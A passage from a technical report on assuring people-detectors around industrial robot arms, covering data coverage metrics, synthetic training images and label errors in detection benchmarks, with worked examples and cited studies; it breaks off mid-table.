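Adding an attribute later takes few or no new tests if the existing ones already vary it. In another example, researchers had 420 descriptions of roads and realised that they should also vary the friction of the surface. All the existing tests assumed normal friction, so covering the three other levels took 63 more. When they instead assigned friction levels to the 420 old tests at random, they needed no new tests in nine trials out of ten. A team recording in a factory should therefore vary loads, lamps and clothes from the start, even if it doesn't yet plan to count them, because it can label them afterwards.

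The same program can check a finished dataset. Gladisch and colleagues recorded whether each of 34 kinds of object was present or absent in the street images of Cityscapes, which gives 2,244 possible pairs of values. The 2,307 training images covered 89.8 per cent of these pairs and the 464 validation images covered 82.9 per cent, although just 13 descriptions generated by PICT would cover them all. Someone still has to read the list of missing pairs, because some matter little for safety. Several pairs missing from the training set involved labels that never varied, such as the one for the recording car, and adding a street scene without that car would do little to make the detector safer.

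These experiments measured coverage, not how often a detector missed people. Covering pairs of conditions works well in ordinary software because most faults there depend on only a few conditions at once. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes this, and that earlier uses of the method on neural networks aimed for diverse tests but did not predict how combined conditions affect the network.

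### One image is not enough

Requiring each combination to appear once is a convention from software testing. Many software faults are deterministic, meaning that the program fails every time it receives a certain combination of inputs, so one test of that combination reveals the fault. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain why this reasoning does not apply to learned models. A model learns through repetition, so a combination that appears once in the training data may not influence it. A single test image is also weak evidence, because even a poor detector can pass by luck.

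Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended the coverage formulas to include how often each combination occurs. Four years earlier, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, had proposed setting a minimum number of images for each combination. They call their measure projection coverage, because it looks at only k attributes at a time and ignores the rest, as a shadow ignores depth. If combination c needs r(c) images and the dataset has n(c), coverage is

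Σ min(n(c), r(c)) / Σ r(c),

with both sums running over all valid combinations of k attributes. Because of the minimum in the numerator, a surplus of one combination can't make up for a shortage of another.

Their small example has three attributes with three values each. Each value needs two data points, and each pair of values from different attributes needs four. The dataset has six points, three of one kind, two of a second and one of a third. It scores 15 out of 18 (83 per cent) for single values but only 18 out of 108 (17 per cent) for pairs.

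Cheng and colleagues set the minimum for a combination by multiplying the weights of its values. If "crouching" and "under 100 lux" each have a weight of 3 and everything else has a weight of 1, the team needs at least nine images of people crouching in dim light and three of people crouching in bright light. The weights help direct effort, but they are someone's judgement of importance, and a minimum of nine doesn't correspond to any particular miss rate. The team should also count separate encounters with different people towards the minimum, not frames.

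Even a high minimum may not help training as much as expected. In a pilot study with one public dataset and several older learning algorithms, but no object detectors, Lanus and colleagues made some combinations more common than others in the training data. This sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always undo the effect.

### Comparing proportions

A dataset with enough examples of every combination may still contain them in very different proportions from those of an ordinary working day. Stefani and colleagues check proportions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D introduced earlier, which requires a target distribution for each attribute. In their aviation study, the preferred source for this target is real-world data, followed by representative simulations. If neither exists, the developers may use a physically reasonable assumption,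 such as a bell curve, and failing that, expert knowledge or an existing standard. They mark an attribute without any of these as undefined, and they record where each target came from.

A factory that has recorded its own hall can count how often people crouch there. A manufacturer that sells to many factories has no single set of frequencies for its dataset to match, since clothing, posture and light differ between a welding shop and a packing hall.

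The researchers propose these bands for D.

| D | Rating | Meaning for the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | Excellent | Strong evidence |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Good | Generally acceptable, with reasons |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Moderate | Collect more data where it is short |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | Poor | The argument is weaker |
| 0.50 or more | Fail | The claim is at risk |

The limits follow common ways of interpreting such measures and aren't based on any measured effect on safety. A bad rating can also result from a poorly chosen target distribution. The aircraft data reached about 90 per cent of the altitude bands but clustered near zero, and D came to 1.04, a clear fail. The researchers attributed this partly to the broad bell curve they had assumed as the target, because real encounters cluster at small differences in altitude.

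They first tried a more familiar tool, the chi-squared test. It compares the observed count O in each band with the expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

If χ² exceeds a limit, the test rejects the hypothesis that the data follow the target. But χ² grows with the size of the dataset even when the proportions stay the same. Suppose the target is an equal split between two bands of light and the data are split 50.5 to 49.5. With 1,000 images, χ² is 0.1, far below the usual limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million images, it is 197, so the same trivial difference fails the test. In the aircraft data, the test rejected even a quantity that matched its target almost perfectly (D = 0.0002), however many bands the researchers used. Video makes the problem worse because the test treats neighbouring frames as independent observations.

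Dividing by the number of images, n, removes the growth. The researchers therefore report Cramér's V alongside D. In this setting, V is √(χ²/n). In the example with two bands of light, V is 0.01 for both datasets.

Both measures cover one attribute at a time, so they don't show which combinations the data contain. In the invented dataset below, 90 per cent of people are upright and 90 per cent are in bright light. Suppose the hall has the same proportions, and that posture and light are unrelated there.

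| Share of dataset | Bright | Dim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Crouching | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Total | 90% | 10% | 100% |

D is zero, a perfect score, for each attribute, yet the dataset contains nobody crouching in dim light. Such people make up 1 per cent of encounters in the hall. D for the four combinations together is 0.08, which still rates as "good". The gap shows only in the count of pairs, because three of the four combinations appear in the data.

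### Does coverage predict performance?

For a safety argument, coverage matters only if gaps in it go along with misses. To study this link, researchers often compare two datasets directly. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for the purpose. For datasets A and B, it is

|Aₜ \ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|,

the share of A's combinations that do not appear in B. If A is the data from use and B is the training data, a value of zero means that every combination met in use was also in training.

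Cody and colleagues applied the measure to images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They sorted the images by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it falls into on a second network's map of similar images. The table gives their results for pairs.

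| Rotation | Digits read correctly | Upright pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The third column rises steadily as accuracy falls, which is the correlation the researchers report. A safety engineer would care more about the last column, which gives the share of conditions met in use that are missing from the training data. That share stays between 5 and 10 per cent while accuracy falls from 95 to 17 per cent.

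The result was clearer for individual images. At 45 degrees, the network classified 49 per cent of digits correctly when the training data contained all of an image's pairs, and 18 per cent when at least one pair was missing. Images with missing pairs were harder, but the network still misclassified about half of the fully covered images at 45 degrees and 79 per cent of them at 90 degrees. An engineer could reasonably use missing pairs to decide what to test next, but could not reasonably assume that the covered conditions are safe.

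The correlation also depended on the choice of attributes. It disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the similarity map, because turning a digit hardly changes its ink and doesn't open its loops. Coverage can't predict a failure whose cause doesn't affect any listed attribute.

Cody and Freeman later looked at six datasets of tables rather than images, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. In almost every case, coverage differed between the examples a model classified correctly and those it got wrong, though the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset. Group size may explain some of the difference, because the researchers counted how many of the training combinations were absent from each group. If a model is right nine times in ten, the group of errors is only a ninth as large as the group of correct classifications, so it would lack more combinations even if it were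 picked at random.

Coverage has also had modest success as a guide to collecting data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that use missing combinations to choose which examples to label. The best of them came first in six comparisons, while an established method that ignores coverage came first in seven. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) varied the training data by recorded conditions such as season and time of day, and used the results to decide what to collect next. This worked better than choosing conditions at random, including for a detector that finds airplanes in aerial images.

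Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026) report the closest test on detectors in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*. They drew subsets, usually of 3,000 images, from each of four large image pools and skewed each subset in one respect: the number of objects per image, their apparent size or the mix of object types. They then trained the same detector on each subset and compared average precision across all object types. The unskewed subsets did best. How closely a subset's proportions matched the target predicted the ranking of the scores fairly well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

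In a second experiment, Nam and colleagues made 18 training sets of 10,000 computer-generated images, all with the same numbers, sizes and types of objects. Detectors trained on these sets scored between 0.110 and 0.199. Since the counted attributes were identical, this nearly twofold difference came from the appearance of the images, which such counts do not capture.

Their study measured average precision and how well proportions match a target. It did not measure pairwise coverage or missed people. Neither it nor the other studies here tested whether pairwise coverage predicts a person detector's miss rate. A team can run a small version of that test by training two detectors on the same number of images, one with images of people crouching in dim light and one without that combination, then comparing how often each misses people crouching in dim light. Repeating this for a dozen pairs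 would show whether gaps in the team's own table lead to more missed people.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of many simple computing units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level for at least one test image. It describes activity inside the network rather than the situations in the images, which data coverage describes.

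The idea of covering neurons comes from ordinary software, where testers check that they have run every branch of a program. A programmer wrote each branch for some purpose, so an unused branch points to an untested situation. Neurons have no such purpose. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers can't enforce what a neuron means and can only try to work it out afterwards, so covering neurons is less likely to help directly. They add that a strict coverage rule from safety-critical software becomes either trivial or unworkable when applied to a network, depending on the type of neuron. A set of varied images of upright workers might activate nearly every neuron without including anyone crouching.

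There is also experimental evidence against it. In 2019, Li, Ma, Xu and Cao reported initial experiments in which coverage of a network's internal structure did not correlate with the number of natural images the network got wrong. They also argued that most of the combinations these measures count belong to artificial inputs designed to fool the network, and that hardly any belong to natural inputs.

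Cody and colleagues say that their digit experiment refutes the claim about correlation. They reason that measuring the data is equivalent to measuring the network's first layer. This isn't convincing, because they counted four hand-picked attributes and not the pixel values that the first layer receives. Their result is some evidence for data coverage, but it doesn't answer the objection to neuron coverage.

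Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that even when the data cover the operating domain, very different inputs can end up close together in a network's internal representation. For example, a detector might represent a worker in grey overalls and a grey machine almost identically. Internal measurements could help engineers find such cases, but they could not tell from the percentage of active neurons whether the detector misses the worker.

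### Four choices to justify

A coverage figure means little unless the developer also states what was counted. With the eight attributes above, a well-designed set of 500 images could cover every pair and every triple of attribute values but no more than 1 per cent of the full combinations, so the developer could truthfully report coverage of either 100 per cent or 1 per cent.

The engineer should be able to give a reason for including or leaving out each attribute the team considered. For example, a good reason to leave out lighting is that the lamps are always on and staff can't switch them off. Without a reason like this, the team can test an attribute by having the same person repeat the same movements while only that attribute changes, and checking whether the detector's confidence drops.

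An engineer can check a band by splitting it in two and comparing the miss rates in the halves. If the rates differ clearly, the band is too wide. It also helps to record data near the difficult end of each band, for example with 25 per cent of the person visible in the band from 20 to 40 per cent.

The choice of t depends on how many conditions must coincide before the detector fails. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency anticipates pairwise coverage of operating parameters in its guidance, but t can differ between attributes. Posture, clothing, light and visible fraction all affect how much a person stands out from the background, so their effects are likely to compound. The team could cover every combination of these four attributes, at most 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 480, and otherwise cover only pairs.

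The minimum count should follow from the miss rate the team wants to rule out, and it largely determines how much work data collection takes. Ten separate encounters for each of the 480 combinations make 4,800. At two minutes each, staging them would take 160 hours, and some would be difficult to stage, such as a person in a full protective suit lying mostly hidden in near-darkness.

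## Adding computer-generated people and scenes

Some combinations of conditions are slow to stage, and others are too dangerous, such as a worker lying under a moving robot arm. Companies do not want to wait to record a real accident. Developers can generate these images by computer instead, which also lets them change one condition, such as the colour of a suit, while keeping everything else in the picture the same.

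### Three ways to make the images

In the first method, rendering, developers build a three-dimensional model of the hall, place body models in it and compute what the camera would record. They control posture, clothing, lamps and camera position. The program has the position of every surface, so it can export boxes, outlines, distances and joint positions without a human labeller. For example, the rendered street scenes of Grau and Hagn (2023) include occlusion rates accurate to the pixel.

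Body models are expensive to make, so developers reuse them. Rendered images also tend to look too clean. In *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, Hagn (2024) added lens blur, colour fringes, sensor noise and camera-like exposure to rendered streets. Tuning these effects to match a real dataset raised a model's score on real images by around 7 per cent.

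Developers can also paste a person into a real photograph, which keeps the real room, lighting and camera noise. The pasted person's outline is already known, but someone still has to label anyone else in the photograph. The light on the body may not match the room, and the shadow may be missing. The edge of the cut-out may also be unnaturally sharp, and a detector could learn to rely on that edge.

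*Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) describes inserting virtual pedestrians into the camera images of a real car. Engineers could test a robot cell in a similar way. The arm would move through the locked, empty cell while a program added a virtual person lying beneath it to the colour and depth images, and the engineers would check whether the arm stopped.

Generative models, which learn to produce images from large collections of examples, offer the most variety for the least work. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews their uses, which include creating a whole scene from a description, inserting an object into a photograph, changing someone's appearance or posture, and making a daytime image look like night.

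Image generators give less control than rendering. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, found it difficult to make DALL-E 3 put the right number of cars in the right places, and they had to label its images by hand. If a model edits an existing photograph, the old labels remain correct only if the edit leaves people where they were. Hagn describes models that add a Mercedes star to street images because the recording car's star appears in the real dataset they imitate. If an edit turned a worker's legs into part of a machine, scoring against the old label would count a miss even though there was no longer anything to detect.

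| Method | What developers control | Free labels | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering | Body, posture, clothing, light, camera | Boxes, outlines, joints, distance, visible fraction | Few bodies, images too clean |
| Pasting | Body, position, size | Box and outline of the pasted person | Wrong light, missing shadows, sharp edges |
| Generative editing | Clothing, posture or light, approximately | The photograph's old labels, if they still fit | Invented, altered or missing objects |

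Exact labels can still cause problems if people label real images differently. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compares lidar data from two intersections with data from computer models of them. The boxes around objects were tighter in the computer models than in the human annotations, and the models contained no walking pedestrians.

### SynPeDS and its metadata

*SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022, reprinted in Hagn's dissertation) describes a rendered dataset that the German research project KI Absicherung built to study when pedestrian detectors fail. The dataset contains over 200,000 frames of street scenes, some made with a game engine and others with slower software that simulates light more accurately. Many of the postures come from people wearing motion sensors. They include lying, crawling and sitting, which the researchers did not find in the real dataset they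 used for comparison.

Each pedestrian has more than 50 additional metadata entries, including how much of the body is hidden and by what, the contrast with the background, and the difference in height between shoulders and toes, which is small for someone lying flat. An engineer can sort a detector's misses by any of these properties without labelling anything.

The researchers also designed test scenes modelled on Euro NCAP's car safety tests. In one, a pedestrian steps out between two parked cars. They varied 13 attributes and used PICT to cover every combination of three values. The resulting frames formed part of a test set of more than 16,000. Contrast affected detection, and which part of the pedestrian was visible affected it greatly, but they give no miss rates for these frames.

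They do report results on real photographs, for a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Its score for people is the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotator marked as a person, divided by the number that either marked. The table gives this score as a percentage.

| Real test images | Trained on SynPeDS | Trained on images from the game GTA V | Trained on real images (Cityscapes) |
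|---|---|---|---|
| A2D2 | 42.9 | 47.3 | 45.8 |
| BDD100K | 36.0 | 47.0 | 46.7 |
| Cityscapes | 73.3 | 53.7 | 78.5 |
| India Driving Dataset | 58.7 | 76.7 | 71.8 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.0 |

Training on SynPeDS alone gave a lower score than training on real images in all five tests, by 3 to 13 points. Training on the game images gave a higher score than SynPeDS in four tests and a higher score than real images in three. Stauner and colleagues attribute this to the game having more distinct people, although its figures are less detailed. This fits several studies cited by Hofmeijer and colleagues, in which more variation helped training more than greater realism did.

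### Gloves painted onto real hands

In *GlovEgo-HOI*, Spoto, Leonardi and colleagues (2026) generated data for detecting hands, rather than whole people, in industrial work. Their model detects hands in images taken from a worker's point of view and predicts whether they are gloved and whether they are touching an object.

The researchers rendered 12,790 images and coloured about half of the hands yellow to represent gloves. They also took 15,948 real images of 19 people and used a generative model to add yellow work gloves. To catch unwanted changes, they masked the hands and compared the rest of each image with the original, discarding any pair whose similarity fell below 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. This check can detect altered backgrounds but not badly drawn hands, because the mask covers them.

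They then trained the model on different shares of 1,010 real images, with and without the 8,953 rendered training images, and tested it on 11,221 real images. The scores are average precision in per cent. In the glove columns, a detected hand counts as correct only if the model also correctly classifies it as gloved or not.

| Real training images used | Hands, real only | Hands, rendered and real | Gloves, real only | Gloves, rendered and real |
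|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.0 | | 72.8 |
| 10% | 92.4 | 91.1 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| 25% | 92.4 | 92.2 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| 50% | 92.4 | 94.2 | 78.4 | 84.1 |
| 100% | 95.9 | 95.1 | 84.9 | 84.8 |

Training on about 100 real images gave better hand detection than training on nearly 9,000 rendered ones. Adding the rendered images to the real ones helped most when half of the real images were available. When all of the real images were used, adding the rendered ones slightly worsened hand detection and made almost no difference for gloves, but still raised the score for recognising contact with objects from 49.4 to 51.2 per cent.

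There are reasons for some caution about the gains in the middle rows. The real-only scores for hands and gloves are identical to two decimal places at 10, 25 and 50 per cent, which would be surprising for three separately trained models. The gloves in the real test images are also painted on, and all of them are yellow, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model recognises real gloves, especially black leather ones.

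### Bosch's method for filling gaps

In 2025, researchers at Bosch and the University of Kassel proposed a way to decide which images to generate. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, start from the safety requirements and the written operating domain. They generate test images for combinations of conditions, covering larger combinations only where safety depends on them, and look for conditions in which the detector performs poorly. For each condition o, the detector passes if

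P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α,

where s is its performance, τ the required level and α the accepted chance of being wrong. If τ is 95 per cent of people found and α is 0.05, the developers must be at least 95 per cent sure that the detector finds that many people in condition o.

A condition can fail this test because the detector performs poorly in it or because there are too few test images to tell. The researchers separate these cases because a confirmed weakness may call for more training data, while too few test images call for more testing. The developers then generate training images for the weak conditions that more data can improve, mix them with real images, retrain the detector and test again.

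The concept is sensible, but Moustafa and colleagues report no experiments with it. They also plan to use the same pipeline to generate both the test images used to find a gap and the training images used to fill it. A detector could then do better on the next generated test by learning how protective suits look in this pipeline's images. It would have to be tested on real images of suited people to find out whether it had learned to recognise real suits.

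### What each use has to prove

Generated training images don't need to look real. Adding images of purple workers with badly drawn hands is useful if it lowers the miss rate on real test images without raising it for any group.

Developers need stronger evidence to justify generated test images, because they want to use the results in place of a real test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulation fails to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when it shows a failure that does not occur in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is more dangerous because it can leave a worker under a machine arm that doesn't stop.

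Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving and found that 94 per cent reported some way of measuring the gap or checking a remedy. They warn that reducing a visible difference doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests lead to the same verdict. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) makes the same distinction for image-quality scores, which measure how similar two pictures look, not whether a detector responds to them the same way.

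Different detectors can respond differently to the same rendered images. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to reconstruct recorded street scenes, then rendered them from viewpoints for which they also had real images. All 111 scenes were recorded by day and without heavy rain. The average precision of one detector, FCOS3D, fell by more than half on the rendered images, while that of another, BEVFormer, fell much less. The reconstruction treated every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than people. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) reports a similar difference between two driving models. One detected objects almost equally well in real and rendered images, while the other lost about 3 points on the rendered ones.

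Training a detector on rendered images can narrow the gap. When Lindström and colleagues did this, FCOS3D's average precision rose by 74 per cent on rendered images but fell slightly on real ones. A company that adapts its detector to the simulator this way must also install the adapted version, or it will have tested a different detector from the one in use.

### Comparing matched scenes

A safety argument can include generated test images if the developers first show that the detector fails on the same cases in real and generated images. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) sets two goals for this: the detector should have similar average performance on real and generated data, and it should perceive them similarly.

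1. Record real encounters, including difficult ones in which the detector misses people. Measure where each person, obstacle, lamp and camera is, and note posture and clothing.
2. Generate a counterpart of each encounter from these measurements. Set aside some of the pairs, and don't use them to adjust the generator.
3. Repeat the real encounters with the same people in the same positions. Two real recordings will sometimes give different results, and a generated one can't be expected to agree better than they do. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) uses comparisons between parts of the real data in a similar way.
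4. Run the same version of the detector on everything, with the same confidence threshold.
5. Compare the average miss rates for each group. Then compare the pairs one by one, counting how many people the detector missed in both versions, only in reality, only in the generated version, or in neither.

The invented results below, for 200 encounters and two generators, show why the last comparison is necessary.

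| Result | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in both versions | 16 | 2 |
| Missed only in reality | 4 | 18 |
| Missed only when generated | 4 | 18 |
| Found in both versions | 176 | 162 |
| Miss rate in reality | 10% | 10% |
| Miss rate when generated | 10% | 10% |
| Same result in both versions | 96% | 82% |

Both generators reproduce the average miss rate exactly. Generator A also reproduces 16 of the 20 real misses, but B reproduces only two, as expected by chance (10 per cent of 20). B's 82 per cent agreement with the real results is high only because most people are easy to find. Unrelated misses would give the same agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent).

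The row for people missed only in reality matters most for safety. The engineers should look at each pair in that row, since the cause may be something they can correct, such as fabric that is too bright in the generated image. Even generator A's result is uncertain, because it is based on only 20 real misses. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of real misses it reproduces runs from about 56 to 94 per cent.

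Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao made this kind of comparison for cars. They generated three versions of each of 90 real street images, one restyled to resemble a driving simulator and two redrawn from the original's edges or depth. They counted the cars that a detector found in only one version of a pair, ignoring those that looked small enough to be far away.

Adjusting contrast, brightness and sharpness reduced these disagreements, but the best settings depended on the detector. For the simulator-style images, higher contrast worked best for the FCOS detector and lower contrast for SSD300. At the best settings, FCOS had 105 disagreements on the simulator-style images and 216 on those redrawn from edges, while SSD300 had 105 and 107. A generator that is valid for testing one detector may therefore be unsuitable for another, and developers need to repeat the check after retraining. Cheng and colleagues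 did not test whether their settings work for new scenes.

New scenes are the main difficulty, because developers most want generated images of events that they can't record. They can't record a worker lying under the moving arm, but they can record a volunteer under the locked-off arm and a mannequin under the moving arm, then generate a counterpart of each. If the detector responds similarly to the recorded and generated images in each pair, it is reasonable to give some weight to its results on generated images of a person under the moving arm. The safety argument should state the remaining assumption, which is that this similarity also holds when a person and the moving arm appear together.

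### Full coverage with one suit

A generator can fill every cell of a coverage table overnight, even with only one garment model for each kind of clothing. With six body models and five such garment models, a team could render 100 images of each of the 480 combinations of posture, clothing, light and visible fraction from the previous section, or 48,000 in all. The table would show full coverage and a comfortable minimum count, although every image of a full protective suit would show the same suit.

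If the detector misses people in 30 per cent of suit designs, a test that renders one randomly chosen design 10,000 times still has a 70 per cent chance of using a design that the detector recognises. With ten randomly chosen designs, the chance that the detector recognises all of them falls to about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰).

Rendering faults are systematic. If the software never draws a shadow where a body touches the floor, every person lying down seems to float, and the detector may find them more easily than it would find real people lying in the hall. Because the fault is in every image of that posture, comparing the generated images with one another won't reveal it.

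A large count of computer-generated people can include many versions of the same character. *MOTSynth* (2021) reports over 9,519 unique pedestrian identities, made from 579 game characters by changing clothes, bags, masks, hair and beards, or about 16 versions per character. SynPeDS has 89 person models, or 52 if changes of clothing don't count.

More body models probably help. As the number in SynPeDS grew from 13 to 89, the score for people on the real Cityscapes images rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The dataset also gained more frames and effects such as sensor noise, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the new body models. Hagn's comparison with VALERIE, another rendered dataset, suggests that the extra frames were not the main reason for the rise. Training on VALERIE gave higher overall scores with far fewer frames, and Hagn concludes that adding frames that show the same models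 is not workable.

A coverage table should therefore count real and generated data separately, and give the number of different people, bodies and garments in each combination. SynPeDS makes this possible because its metadata identify the body model and recorded movement for every pedestrian. It also keeps some body models out of the training data, so a test can include bodies the detector has never seen. Images from generative models come with no such metadata, so someone has to look through them and count the different suits.

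For the invented dataset, three rows might look like this.

| Combination | Generated images | Body models | Garment models | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, ordinary clothes, bright, fully visible | 100 | 6 | 1 | 85 |
| Crouching, overalls, dim, half hidden | 100 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Lying, full protective suit, dim, mostly hidden | 100 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The team could improve the last row by borrowing several different suits from the site's fire brigade and suppliers and photographing volunteers wearing them on the floor beside the locked-off arm.

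## Labelling the people and checking the labels

A rendering program can output the position of every person in a synthetic image, but human annotators have to mark the people in photographs of volunteers beside a locked-off arm. Kurzidem and colleagues treat the training data as the detector's specification, which makes each annotator's decision about what to mark a small part of that specification. In a test set, the same decisions become the ground truth for scoring the detector, so a person the annotators overlook can never count as missed.

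### What a labelling guide has to settle

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has annotators label everyone who is recognisable and at least partly visible, according to the guidelines reproduced in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025). They leave out mannequins, statues, posters and reflections. The box around a person includes an umbrella they are carrying, but not objects larger than 2 metres.

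In a robot cell, annotators need to label a hand reaching round a machine as a person, because the robot arm can crush it. They also need to label mannequins that stand in for people. Waymo's rule excludes mannequins, so an annotator following it would not label one lying under the moving arm.

Datasets differ on how to box a partly hidden body. *CityPersons* (2017) uses a full-body box of fixed proportions for pedestrians but boxes only the visible part of people who are sitting. Annotators for *MOT16* (2016) estimate the hidden part from shadows, expected size, and earlier and later frames. *PanoPed* (2026) boxes only the visible part, and *CrowdHuman* (2018) gives each person separate boxes for the full body, the visible part and the head. If the labelling guide does not cover this, annotators decide for themselves. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues,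 2025) found that some of its annotators had boxed estimated full bodies and others only the visible parts.

Most guides also define ignore regions, where the scoring program counts neither misses nor false alarms. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) uses them for people less than 20 pixels tall and for groups whose members annotators can't tell apart. Annotators label people who are sitting, lying or behind glass, but the scoring treats these people as ignore regions too. A detector that never found anyone lying down would score no worse under this rule, so a team that copied the rule would not be testing whether its detector finds an injured worker who is lying down.

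Finally, someone must decide how closely a reported box has to fit the label. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual minimum is 0.5. Suppose a pallet hides the lower 60 per cent of a worker and the label covers the whole body. A detector that boxes the visible part exactly has an IoU of 0.4, which counts as a miss even though the arm would have stopped. A much looser match is enough for an arm that stops whenever anyone is in the area, but a system with several distance zones needs a more accurate position.

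### One detector, several miss rates

In this invented example, a detector is tested on 1,000 people. It misses 9 of the 900 who are clearly visible and upright, 16 of the 40 who are less than 40 per cent visible, 12 of the 30 who are sitting or lying, and 24 of the 30 who show only a hand or foot. Each row of the table leaves out one more group than the row before.

| Who counts | People | Missed | Miss rate |
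|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 61 | 6.1% |
| Without those showing only a hand or foot | 970 | 37 | 3.8% |
| Also without those sitting or lying | 940 | 25 | 2.7% |
| Also without those less than 40% visible | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |

The miss rate can also rise to 9.1 per cent if everyone counts, the labels show full bodies and the minimum IoU is 0.5. The detector boxed only what was visible, so the 24 mostly hidden people and the six hands or feet that it did find then also count as missed.

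The same effect appears in real benchmarks. Braun and colleagues scored one pedestrian detector under two rules for cyclists and other riders. Its log-average miss rate was 9.4 per cent when they ignored reports of riders and 11.0 per cent when they counted these reports as false alarms. The detector's reports were the same, but the extra false alarms meant that it needed a higher confidence threshold to stay at the measure's false-alarm levels. On the CityPersons images, their detection method scored 17.2 per cent with their own definition of a "reasonable" pedestrian and 12.2 per cent with earlier researchers' definition.

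A strict overlap rule can give even careful humans low scores. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, asked people to find the pedestrians in Caltech, a set of American street videos. These people clearly beat the best detectors of the time until the required IoU rose to 0.8, when errors in the original labels removed their lead. Annotators had drawn boxes on some frames, and software had placed the rest by assuming that pedestrians moved in straight lines. People bob up and down as they walk, so most of the boxes were slightly off.

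### How many labels are missing

In the broadest recent check, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known image collections. Three annotators in turn marked objects with points, each adding those that earlier annotators had missed. Others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people voted on what each box contained. Experts then searched 500 or 600 images from each collection for objects that still had no label.

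| Collection | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels | People in original labels | People in new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 11,004 | 16,667 |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 10,129 | 11,473 |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 4,487 | 7,381 |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 21,413 | 21,663 |

The percentages cover all kinds of objects, and KITTI's counts of people include only pedestrians. Some missing labels are not mistakes, because KITTI deliberately leaves some regions unlabelled and COCO often puts a single box round a crowd. Most of the unlabelled objects are small. The number of missing boxes on KITTI falls from 22,710 to 961 if we count only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and where annotators largely agreed on what they were. People near a robot arm usually appear much taller than that in the image, so a factory team can expect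 to miss fewer of them when labelling.

Posture may matter as well as size. KITTI labels sitting people separately, and their number rose from 222 to 1,030, a much steeper increase than for pedestrians.

In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues examined only the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 pedestrian labels. Between 18 and 49 per cent of pedestrians had a missing or badly placed box, depending on the minimum size, the required certainty and the treatment of ignore regions. Even under the strictest conditions, 42 pedestrians had no label.

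### Finding errors and correcting them

Searching every image again takes a lot of work, so most methods use a detector to suggest where to look. If the detector confidently reports a person where there is no label, the label may be missing, so a human checks. Penquitt and colleagues compared several ways of ranking these reports and found that sorting them by the detector's confidence worked better than three purpose-built methods. At its best setting, this ranking found 62 per cent of the label errors in KITTI and 44 per cent in Cityscapes. More than 40 per cent of the suggestions in KITTI and more than 70 per cent in Cityscapes were not label errors.

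Old labels are worth keeping during a correction. The new COCO labels lacked 3,057 boxes that the original annotators had drawn, and reviewers judged two thirds of these valid. Restoring those that passed a further vote cut the share of missing objects from 6.1 to 3.6 per cent. Cheap, lower-quality corrections can add more errors than they remove, as Penquitt and colleagues found when they simulated correcting KITTI.

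Correcting the labels can change scores considerably. The table gives average precision across all object types, in per cent, for the same detectors scored against the original and the new labels.

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
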